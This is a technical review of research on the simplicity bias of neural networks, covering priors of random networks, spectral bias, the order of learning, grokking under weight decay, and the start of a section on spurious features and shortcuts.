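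Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that a network with random weights would produce a given set of labels for 10,000 images sorted into two groups. The estimate fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomised more of the labels, so a random network is far more likely to produce the real labels than scrambled ones. A PAC-Bayes bound calculated from these probabilities limited a convolutional network's error to at most 13.4% on MNIST, where the measured error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR10, where it was 32.0%. The bounds are loose, but they place the data sets in the correct order of error.

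### An upper bound on the probability

A general argument suggests why frequent functions should be simple. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, applied it to any fixed procedure that turns random inputs into outputs. For a network, the random input is the weights and the output is the function. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone who knows the architecture and the rule for drawing weights can, in principle, go through every weight setting at a given precision and calculate the probability P(f) of every function.
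2. From these probabilities they can build a code that gives f a code word of at most −log₂ P(f) + 1 bits, so that frequent functions get short code words.
3. A program can then produce f from its code word and a description of the procedure. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is therefore at most −log₂ P(f) plus the length of that description and a constant.
4. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant), where the constant now includes the description of the procedure. Since K is incomputable, experimenters substitute a compression score K̃ and allow for its different scale.

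The result is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the procedure but not on f. With a = 1 and b = 0, the limit is the weight that a program of K̃ bits has in Solomonoff's prior.

This is only an upper limit, so it does not require simple functions to be frequent. A procedure that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, an output whose probability is far below the bound must come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so such outputs have a limited total probability. A function drawn at random will therefore usually have a probability near the bound, though a particular simple function can still be rare.

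The argument also requires the description of the procedure to be short compared with K(f). This is doubtful for functions of seven inputs, because a truth table specifies such a function in 128 bits, while a program that builds the network and samples its weights could easily take several hundred. At this size, the measured fit is the evidence for the bound, and the derivation gives a reason to expect something similar in larger systems.

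### Ordered and chaotic networks

ReLU networks have a similar prior whatever the scale of their random weights, which makes it hard to show that the prior causes good generalisation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* uses tanh units instead, because their prior does change with the scale. A tanh unit squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. If the weights are small, the network is in the ordered regime, and two similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. Large weights push the units to their extremes, so a slight difference between two inputs can flip a unit and grow with each layer. The network is then in the chaotic regime, and similar inputs often produce unrelated outputs.

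Mingard and colleagues sampled tanh networks with ten layers and seven binary inputs, increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ, from 1 to 8. At σ = 1 the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest would appear about once in 30 trillion draws.

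What matters is how the bias compares with the number of complex functions. Each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If the prior of each function is proportional to 2^(−αK), the total prior of all functions with complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

The table compares functions of 20 bits with functions of 120 bits.

| α | Odds, one 20-bit function to one 120-bit function | Odds, all 20-bit functions to all 120-bit functions |
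|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2¹¹⁰ to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 2⁹⁰ to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2⁸⁰ to 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |

At α = 1 the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution at σ = 1. At σ = 8 the networks overwhelmingly computed complex functions, even though any individual simple function was more probable than any individual complex one.

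They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the ordered networks had much lower test error than the chaotic ones. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. Since both fitted the training rows perfectly, the difference in test error came from which solutions they found. The ordered network's most common solution was typically simpler than the target, while the chaotic network's solutions were usually more complex.

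The same pattern appeared with images. Fully connected tanh networks made more test errors on MNIST and CIFAR10 as σ increased, and adding layers made this worse. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the ordered networks' advantage shrank.

The measured prior also predicts how a complex target recovers as data accumulate. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ, so after training

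weight on complexity K ∝ prior weight on K × (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where ε is the average error of the few best functions at that complexity. Suppose a simple function starts out 2²⁰ times as probable as the target but is wrong on a quarter of the rows. By this formula it loses its lead after about 48 examples. Predictions made in this way from untrained networks closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks reached, for three targets and several sizes of training set. This is good evidence that, in these small networks, complex functions are down-weighted and data can bring them back.

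A prior can also be too steep. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) proves that a Zipfian prior is necessary for efficient learning. (If about 2^K functions are at least as simple as a function with a complexity of K bits, that function's rank is about 2^K, so Zipf's law nearly matches a prior of 2^(−K).) A flatter prior guarantees some test error, while a steeper one underfits many target functions. The steeper prior resembles the row for α = 1.1, where complex functions keep a non-zero prior but take much more data to learn.

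### Formula length and depth

Mingard also studies a simplified network with discrete weights, for which the relevant measure of complexity can be determined exactly. Each such network corresponds to a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of cases joined by "or", where each case joins inputs or their negations by "and". For example, "exactly one of three inputs is 1" needs three cases, one for each input that could be 1. The length of a function's shortest formula corresponds to the smallest weight norm of any network that computes it. Musat's theorem for looped transformers relates program length to weight norm in a similar way.

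With random weights, the probability of a function falls exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Trained networks can learn functions with short formulas but not long ones. Weight decay strengthens the bias that random weights already have by further penalising formula length, and it significantly improved generalisation.

Formula length and compression give conflicting estimates of parity's complexity. A DNF formula for the parity of seven inputs needs a separate term for each of the 64 rows with an odd number of ones, and each term must include all seven inputs. No function of seven inputs needs more terms. But parity's truth table has a lower Lempel-Ziv complexity than a typical one because long stretches of it repeat. Mingard treats parity as a special case with poor generalisation, which is consistent with its long formula but not with its lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

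*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the prior's bias towards low-entropy functions, which output 1 for nearly all inputs or for nearly none. This is different from a bias towards short descriptions. The rule "the last input bit is 1" is very short but has the highest possible entropy, because it outputs 1 for exactly half of all inputs.

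Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves for another layered system that increasing depth first brings the distribution of outputs closer to algorithmic probability, which gives short programs the most weight. With still more depth, the distribution collapses onto "true" and "false", so a random machine almost always computes a constant. Mingard finds that the prior of chaotic tanh networks instead becomes uniform at infinite depth. Adding layers can therefore make the bias towards simple functions extreme or remove it, depending on the units and the scale of the weights.

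### Activation functions that favour complexity

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues traced the preference for simple functions to the ReLU activation function. If the activation function sets the bias, changing it should produce networks that prefer more complex functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues developed a method that learns the activation function, to find the shape that works best on a given task.

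The learned functions beat ReLU on several kinds of task by giving the network a prior towards greater complexity:

- tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements;
- regression, where the network predicts a number;
- shortcut learning, where an easy cue matches the label in training and misleads the network later;
- grokking on algorithmic tasks, where test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted its training data.

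Adapting the activation function to a task should give some improvement over a fixed one, so the direction of the change is more informative than the improvement itself. On image tasks, the same search ended with functions nearly identical to ReLU and GeLU, a smoother relative of ReLU, so the method does not favour complexity everywhere. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is not universally useful. They also note that neural networks have historically struggled with tabular data and regression.

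This fits the results for tanh networks, where a weaker bias hurt most on simple targets. If a task has a complex target, a ReLU network may not get enough data to overcome its prior. Changing the activation function can then make the target easier to learn without adding data.

### Random sampling against gradient descent

The prior describes networks before training, so training could add its own bias. One test is to draw random weights repeatedly until a network gets every training label right. This guess-and-check procedure returns each function that fits the data with probability proportional to its prior. Its results therefore reflect what the architecture alone would favour, and any consistent difference from gradient descent must come from training.

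Valle Pérez and colleagues made an early comparison of SGD with random sampling on their seven-input network, using the Gaussian process to estimate the sampling probabilities instead of actually sampling weights. Two variants of SGD found individual functions with probabilities close to these estimates, though with some scatter. The team chose these variants because plain SGD never reached zero training error on the task. Random sampling would eventually find a perfect fit, so this failure comes from the training method.

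Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues extended the comparison to many data sets and architectures in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* summarises the result, the two sets of probabilities agree to first order, although training settings can cause smaller deviations. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko object that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that do not apply directly to practical networks. Mingard's thesis also limits the claim to wide networks and examines where it fails and networks start to learn features.

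Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022. Among all weight settings that fit the training data, they argued, those that generalise well take up much more of the space, so SGD lands on them mainly because they are common. Later tests disagreed, as Pakman and colleagues recount:

- Peleg and Hein (2024) used guess-and-check for two-class problems with up to 32 training examples. The resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier positive results to the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation.
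- Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation method from molecular physics on larger training sets. In many models, the most common kind of low-loss network did as well as or better than one trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. Guess-and-check could not test this because it quickly becomes too slow as the training set grows. If a random network's answers were independent guesses among ten classes, only one draw in 10³⁰ would fit 30 examples. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count very rare states.

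Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The algorithm walks through the possible settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate, g, of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a move with probability

min(1, g(current combination) / g(proposed combination)).

This steers the walk away from common combinations and towards rare ones. After each step, the algorithm raises its estimate for the current combination, by smaller amounts as the visits even out. When all combinations get about the same number of visits, g is proportional to the true counts. Among networks with no training errors, g peaks at the test accuracy of a typical network chosen at random from those that fit the training data perfectly.

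The table shows the test accuracy of the basic model in per cent. Gradient descent used the whole training set at each step, while SGD used small batches. Fashion-MNIST consists of pictures of clothing.

| Data | Training examples | Random perfect fit | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
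| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Guessing would score 10%, so the architecture alone accounts for much of the learning, especially with more data. Training still raises the score in every row. The noise of random batches probably doesn't cause this gain, because full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons across all three models.

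On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent over a random perfect fit shrank from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that training bias dominates when data are scarce and that architecture matters more as the data grow. The trend has exceptions, such as a deeper model on MNIST, where the gap fell to 8.3 points with 300 examples but rose to 12.6 with 600.

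The conclusion also depends on how one measures gradient descent's advantage. With 30 MNIST examples, the random networks in the table make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they make 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The gap in percentage points should narrow somewhat anyway, since both methods approach 100% accuracy as the data grow. The results reconcile the earlier experiments reasonably well, but they don't show that the contribution of training eventually becomes negligible.

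All this evidence comes from small systems. Direct counting works for functions of seven inputs, and the Wang-Landau runs stopped at 600 training images, with some taking more than 600 hours. Networks whose weights take only two values may also behave differently from ordinary ones. No one has sampled perfect fits of a large language model. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

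### What a compression score can show

Several of these papers use a compression score as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest a link between random networks and Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg rejects the link because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of universal machine and finite resource limits. Resembling such an approximation therefore doesn't distinguish a network from any other computable predictor. He also doubts that it is meaningful to call the measured prior a proxy for Solomonoff's.

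*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. Standard compressors detect statistical regularities such as repetition, but they can find none in some sequences that short programs generate, such as the digits of π. The paper favours the Coding Theorem Method, which runs many small programs and counts how often each output appears. This is a kind of sampling experiment, with programs in place of weights. A good test would check whether the predictor can distinguish sequences that compress equally well but come from programs of different complexity.

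The upper bound does not refute the objection that every predictor has a simplicity bias in some language, because its derivation uses a code built from the network's own probabilities. The measured correlation is informative because nobody designed Lempel-Ziv compression for neural networks, and because formula size and sensitivity give similar results.

The criticism does not undermine the experimental findings, which do not depend on Solomonoff's theory. Random networks of several kinds strongly favour functions that are simple as measured by a standard compressor, and weakening this preference raises test error on simple targets. Sterkenburg accepts that the match between the measured prior and real-world data is interesting and possibly significant, but he regards it as a starting point and wants researchers to work out which kinds of data suit this bias, as Teney and colleagues have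 begun to do.

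## Training experiments on the order of learning

Sampling random weights shows which functions an architecture favours, but not how training reaches one. To study that, researchers measure a network's function at many points during training. Networks usually learn broad regularities before details, and real patterns before noise. Grokking seems to be an exception, because the network memorises its examples long before it learns the rule behind them.

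### Patterns before noise

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues studied when memorisation happens in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR10 with random ones and tracked accuracy on the training set and a separate validation set. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

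The networks' functions also became more complex during training. Arpit and colleagues measured complexity as the share of validation images that the network would label differently after a change too small for a person to notice (at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255). This share grew gradually, then rose sharply once the networks began to fit the noise.

In another test, they trained a network 100 times for one epoch (a single pass through the data), each time with new initial weights and a new order of examples. Of 1,000 real images, the network classified many either correctly in almost every run or incorrectly in almost every run. When the images were pure noise, the network's accuracy varied between images no more than chance would produce. The real images evidently contained patterns that the network learned reliably within one epoch, and some images fitted those patterns better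 than others.

As the training set grew, the time needed to fit all of it increased much faster when some of the inputs were noise. If the network stored each example separately, the increase should have been the same for real data and noise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real ones much. Networks therefore fit noise late in training, and stopping early or adding dropout can prevent them from fitting it.

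### Low frequencies before high ones

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the waves from the lowest frequency to the highest. It kept to this order even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, which meant that learning the fast waves first would have reduced the error more. The eigenvalue theory predicts the same order.

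They then shifted the trained network's weights by small random amounts. The high-frequency parts of its function degraded much more than the low-frequency parts. Weight settings that produce high-frequency functions therefore take up little of the space of possible weights, so these functions should be rare among random networks as well as slow to learn.

The frequencies of a function of 784 pixels are hard to compute, so the MNIST experiment added a wave of known frequency to the target. A low-frequency wave harmed validation performance, but a high-frequency wave barely affected the best validation score, because the network learned the digits first. In a follow-up that tracked frequency more directly, the network matched the true target at around step 200, then drifted away from it as it fitted the added noise.

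The shape of the data can change the order in which a network learns frequencies. Suppose the inputs lie along a ribbon that zigzags up and down 20 times, and the label is 1 near the top and 0 near the bottom. Along the ribbon the label oscillates 20 times, but as a function of height it changes only once. Rahaman and colleagues confirmed, in theory and experiment, that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated shape. The order of learning therefore depends on the label's frequency in the input space.

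In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found the same bias in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. However, the changes to training that improved CIFAR10 accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. An overall preference for low frequencies therefore doesn't fully describe a good classifier, which is smooth around real images but can change quickly between classes.

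More recent reviews support the basic result. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same order of learning for L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss, so the order is not peculiar to plain gradient descent. The paper treats the bias as a practical obstacle, because networks struggle to solve differential equations whose solutions span a wide range of frequencies. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes, however, that the neural tangent kernel explanation covers only certain situations and some architectures.

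### An early phase that a linear model explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and answers yes if the total is high enough. Their measure is

share explained = [I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)] / I(F; Y),

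where F is the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the true label. I(F; Y) is the mutual information, which is the number of bits that F reveals about Y. I(F; Y | L) is what F still reveals to someone who already knows L. If the share is 1, the network's answers add nothing to the linear classifier's.

The share can be high just because both classifiers are often right. For example, two classifiers that are each right 87% of the time and make unrelated mistakes have a share of 0.52. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared each linear classifier with a random one of the same accuracy. The table gives the shares at the step when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier.

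| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share explained, linear | Share explained, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR10, animal or object | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data, boundary with a sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text assigns 0.80 and 0.31 to the task with the first and last five classes, but a random classifier with 58% accuracy should give about 0.02, so the appendix is probably right.)

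That task provides the strongest evidence, because two classifiers that are barely better than guessing would rarely agree this much by chance. But this doesn't show that the early network has a straight decision boundary, since a network can agree with a linear classifier on nearly all the data and still behave very differently on other inputs.

They extended the test by comparing an 18-layer network with networks of two, four and six layers. The shares were 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 respectively, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for random classifiers. The phases were less distinct than in the linear case, and the number of layers may be a poor measure of complexity.

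Nakkiran and colleagues also claim that the network retains the linear classifier, because the amount of information the two share stays level until the network has fitted every training example. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the linear classifier adds nothing to answers that are already perfect. A network that answered every test question correctly would therefore reach the highest possible value even if it had completely discarded the linear solution.

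Their theorem about memorised noise is more informative. Suppose every example has one shared input, which matches the label 90% of the time, and one private input, drawn from a million possibilities. A linear model trained from zero on 100 such examples gives the shared input a weight of about 0.8. It then fits each example exactly by giving its private input a weight of size 0.2, or 1.8 if the shared input is misleading. A new example almost certainly has a private input whose weight is still zero, so the model relies on the shared one and is right about 90% of the time. The compression bounds could not explain this kind of outcome, in which a model memorises all the noise without harming its predictions.

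### Simple statistics before complex ones

Learning can also progress while the learned function stays equally simple. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a single unit to separate two classes of points, each filling a rectangle. The unit's decision boundary was a straight line throughout training, but its direction came to depend on more detail in the data. At first it depended only on each class's mean, then also on the covariance (how the inputs vary together), and finally on higher-order statistics that distinguish a rectangle from a bell-shaped cloud.

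To test larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues built three imitations of CIFAR10. For the simplest, they drew the images in each class from a Gaussian distribution with the right mean and covariance and no other structure. They made two better imitations, one with a set of generative adversarial networks and the other with a diffusion model. They then trained an 18-layer network on each imitation and tested it on real CIFAR10 images. For about 50 steps, the network trained on the Gaussian images was as accurate as one trained on real images. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for the adversarial networks' images and about 2,000 for the diffusion model's. Until then, the information missing from each imitation evidently did not affect accuracy.

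The order was the same in a vision transformer and in a network already trained on ImageNet. The result for the pretrained network shows that small, uncorrelated initial weights do not fully explain the order.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted each pixel's values across a class to match that pixel's distribution in another class. A photograph of a Pekinese dog given goldfish statistics still looks like a dog, with slightly reddish fur. But between about step 16 and step 4,096 of training, the networks tended to assign such images to the class that supplied the statistics, most strongly around step 512. The effect disappeared later in training.

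They also generated images that matched each class's means and covariances but were otherwise as random as possible. The CIFAR10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person. The networks learned to classify these images early in training and later lost the ability, so their loss on them fell and then rose. Because the networks later misclassified images they had once classified correctly, this is stronger evidence about the order of learning than early accuracy on real images.

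For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, on random text generated from single-token or pair frequencies. The loss followed the same U shape but then fell again, below its earlier minimum. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the statistics of a text as it processes it, so a language model can regain a lost ability through a different mechanism.

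*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, considers these results a promising basis for theory but raises another explanation. Networks may learn common patterns first, and the common patterns in natural data may happen to have simple statistics and low frequencies. The sine-wave experiment is evidence against this being the full explanation, because every example contained all ten waves and networks still learned the slow ones first. The question is open for photographs and text. Settling it would require data in which simple patterns are rare and complex ones are common.

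### People learning the same rules

In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared people with networks on one task. They asked 87 people to sort drawings of bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two options for each, which gives eight bees. Participants saw all eight in each of 48 blocks and learned from feedback. A rule based on a single feature did better than chance but could not sort every bee correctly.

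For example, suppose a bee is good if it has at least two of three desirable features. Judging by wings alone gives the right answer for six of the eight possible bees. This shortcut has an average sensitivity of 1, because only changing the wings changes the answer, while the full rule has an average sensitivity of 1.5.

Both people and networks with 20 hidden units (averaged over 1,000 runs) learned the bees that fit the single-feature rule faster than the other bees. Sensitivity also rose during learning in both groups. Rubruck and colleagues could calculate the networks' sensitivity directly, but because people answer inconsistently, they had to use a statistical model of people's choices to infer which rule each person was using at each moment.

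After training, the participants judged bees with one feature hidden and received no feedback. This analysis included only 20 people. They had learned tasks where any of the three features could serve as the initial shortcut, and had finished with more than 87.5% of their answers correct. The more a person had relied on a feature during learning, the more they relied on it when judging the incomplete bees. So people seem to fall back on their early rule even after learning a better one.

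The test partly forces them to do so, because hiding a feature can make the full rule impossible to apply. If a bee in the example above has one desirable and one undesirable feature visible, the answer depends on the hidden one. The result therefore shows what people do when they can't apply the full rule, but not whether they prefer the simpler one. Rubruck and colleagues did not run this test on the networks.

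### Grokking

Power and colleagues (2022) described grokking in small networks that learn arithmetic tables. A standard case is addition modulo 113, in which 70 + 50 = 7. The network trains on perhaps 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. It soon gets all of these right but does no better than chance on the remaining pairs. If training continues on the same pairs, accuracy on the others eventually rises to nearly perfect over a few thousand steps.

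Nanda and colleagues (2023) took such a network apart and found that it adds numbers by rotation:

1. It places each number n on a circle at an angle of 2πkn/113, for a few whole-number frequencies k, and stores the sine and cosine of the angle.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers a and b by identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
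3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), adds the scores over the frequencies and picks the highest.

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. With only the frequency k = 1, an answer that is too high by one would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's score of 1. With the frequencies 1, 20 and 45 together, the correct answer scores 3 and that wrong answer scores only 0.64.

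Nanda and colleagues found that this circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that test accuracy jumped when the memorising weights faded. As with the parities that Barak and colleagues studied, the network made steady progress while its accuracy stayed flat.

Weight decay makes the memorising weights fade. Once the network has fitted its training pairs, the error produces almost no gradient, so weight decay shrinks every weight the network doesn't need. Memorising takes additional weights for each pair, while the rotation circuit uses the same weights for all of them. By relying more on the circuit and less on memory, the network can therefore keep its training answers correct with a smaller total norm.

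This saving exists only when there is enough data. Suppose that memorising one pair adds 0.01 to the squared weight norm and that the rotation circuit adds 20 in total. With 3,830 pairs, memorising adds about 38, so weight decay favours the circuit. With 1,000 pairs, memorising adds only 10, so weight decay favours memorising however long training lasts. Just above the break-even point of 2,000 pairs, the circuit adds only slightly less than memorising, and the switch may take impractically long. Power and colleagues found that networks needed more and more training to generalise as the training set shrank. Training may end before the network learns the general rule whether the data set is below the break-even point or just above it, but longer training can help only if it is above.

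### Fitting first, shrinking later

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that small weight decay splits training into two phases under fairly general conditions. The weights first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set of points where the training loss has zero gradient. Then, after a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, they drift slowly along this set towards a smaller norm. Halving the weight decay should therefore roughly double the delay before the network generalises. Experiments on several artificial regression tasks confirmed the mechanism.

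*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) claims more specifically that, in the second phase, the weights move in the direction that reduces their norm fastest without raising the training loss. In the paper's smallest example, a model that should learn to add three numbers predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. It trains on a single data point, in which all three inputs are 1 and the answer is 3, so any weights that add up to 3 fit it.

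Suppose the weights start at (3, 0, −3), the learning rate is 0.1 and λ is 0.001. The training example pushes all three weights up equally, and after 13 steps 99% of the error is gone. The weights are then near (4, 1, −2), so the model answers 7 for 2 + 1 + 1. Weight decay pulls them in a straight line towards (1, 1, 1), the smallest weights that fit, but takes about 46,000 steps to cover 99% of the distance. Without weight decay they would stay near (4, 1, −2), because the direction between the two solutions has eigenvalue zero.

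This example reproduces the delay in grokking with only three weights and no hidden circuit. The mechanism would fail if the true rule were 3x₁. The weights (3, 0, 0) would then be correct, but training would still end at (1, 1, 1), which has a smaller norm. Shrinking the norm improves generalisation only if the true rule needs small weights.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) likewise attributes everything that happens after memorisation to biases of the optimiser. Its analysis covers any optimiser for which

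‖W after a step‖² ≤ (1 − λ) ‖W before it‖² + ρ,

where W is a matrix of weights and ρ limits how much the gradient can add in one step. The paper proves that SGD and three popular alternatives (AdamW, Muon and Lion) meet this condition if the gradients are bounded. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the squared norm eventually stays below about ρ/λ. This explains why grokking need not depend on one optimiser, but an upper limit on the norm does not by itself show that training finds the smallest one.

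### Does grokking contradict "simple first"?

Grokking contradicts the claim that networks learn simpler functions first, if simplicity means a short description. Listing the answers to 3,830 pairs of numbers takes about 26,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer, while a program for addition modulo 113 might take 200 bits. A learner that minimised description length would prefer the program after about 30 examples, but the network memorises thousands of answers first.

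The same network would learn the rule quickly if learning part of it reduced the error. In the photographs that Arpit and colleagues used, many individual features correlate with the label, so gradient descent makes progress on real patterns immediately. In modular addition, knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't help predict the answer, because all 113 answers remain equally likely. Each memorised pair does reduce the error, so gradient descent finds the long, memorised solution sooner than the short rule.

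The claim that networks learn simple patterns first becomes true by definition if "simple" means whatever training finds first, as some researchers would define it. The results on frequency, linearity and statistical order avoid this circularity because each uses a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the order of learning. They show that networks learn several kinds of simple pattern early. But description length does not reliably predict the order of learning, as parities show.

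### A search for short programs, or a greedy collection

Some researchers describe deep learning as an approximate search for short programs that explain the data. They point to circuits such as the one for modular addition, and to image networks in which Olah and colleagues (2020) found car detectors built from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. A rival description is that training is greedy. In this view, each stage of training adds whatever reduces the error most easily, building on what the network has already learned without looking ahead to a more elegant solution.

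Both descriptions predict networks built from reusable parts, so finding such parts does not show which is right. Their predictions differ when a short solution has no parts that help on their own. Suppose one solution consists of two 8-bit pieces that each reduce the error separately, and another is a single 12-bit piece that helps only when complete. The 12-bit solution is 4 bits shorter, but a blind search would need up to 4,096 attempts to find it, compared with up to 256 for each 8-bit piece, or 512 in all. A search that favours short programs should end with the 12-bit solution, and a greedy learner with the 16-bit one.

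The evidence favours the greedy description. Abbe and colleagues showed that adding intermediate terms to a parity function makes the function longer, but networks learn it much faster. Modular addition also fits, because the network first memorises thousands of separate answers, each of which reduces the training loss on its own.

The descriptions also differ on what happens to early solutions when a shorter one becomes available. A purely greedy learner would keep the early solutions and add to them. In grokking, the network instead removes its memorised answers and ends with the shorter program, as the program-search description predicts. Nakkiran and colleagues report that networks retain early linear solutions, which seems to support the greedy description, but their measure cannot distinguish keeping a linear solution from replacing it with a better one. They also trained without weight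 decay, which removes memorised answers in grokking.

A third difference is that, when a problem has more than one solution, a greedy learner should pick up several if they are about equally easy, while a search for the shortest program should settle on one. The network for modular addition uses several frequencies, although one would in principle be enough to identify the correct answer. This only weakly supports the greedy description, because extra frequencies also widen the gap between right and wrong answers.

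The two descriptions fit different stages of grokking, and the theory of norm minimisation connects them. *The Geometry of Grokking* describes the second phase as greedy too, but reducing the norm instead of the error. Musat showed that the smallest possible norm corresponds closely to the shortest program in looped networks, so a greedy process could reach a short program if it did not get stuck on the way. It cannot get stuck in the three-weight example, because the solutions form a flat plane with a single point where the norm is lowest. The solutions of a real network form a curved surface that may have many local minima of the norm, and the drift could stop at one far from the shortest program.

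Modular addition is a favourable case, because the short program can develop while the network still relies on memorised answers. A harder test would use a short rule that gives no benefit until it is complete, and a longer set of heuristics that fits the same training data. If training with weight decay still replaced the heuristics with the short rule, that would be good evidence for the program-search description. If the heuristics remained, training would have failed to reach the short rule even though the network could represent it and the data were sufficient to identify it.

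## Experiments with features that compete

A simple rule and a complex rule can both fit the training data while relying on different parts of the input. Experimenters can build such data, train a network on it, and then change one part of the input to see which rule the network uses. They can also look inside the network for traces of the rule it does not use.

### Shortcuts and how to find them

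A feature is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, that a network could use to predict the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, define spurious correlations as patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the true labelling rule. In ImageNet, for example, most photographs of butterflies also show flowers. A feature that is spuriously correlated with the label is a spurious feature, and the feature that determines the label is the core feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, call a feature a "shortcut" if it solves the training task but doesn't generalise robustly. For example, one network trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in X-ray scans.

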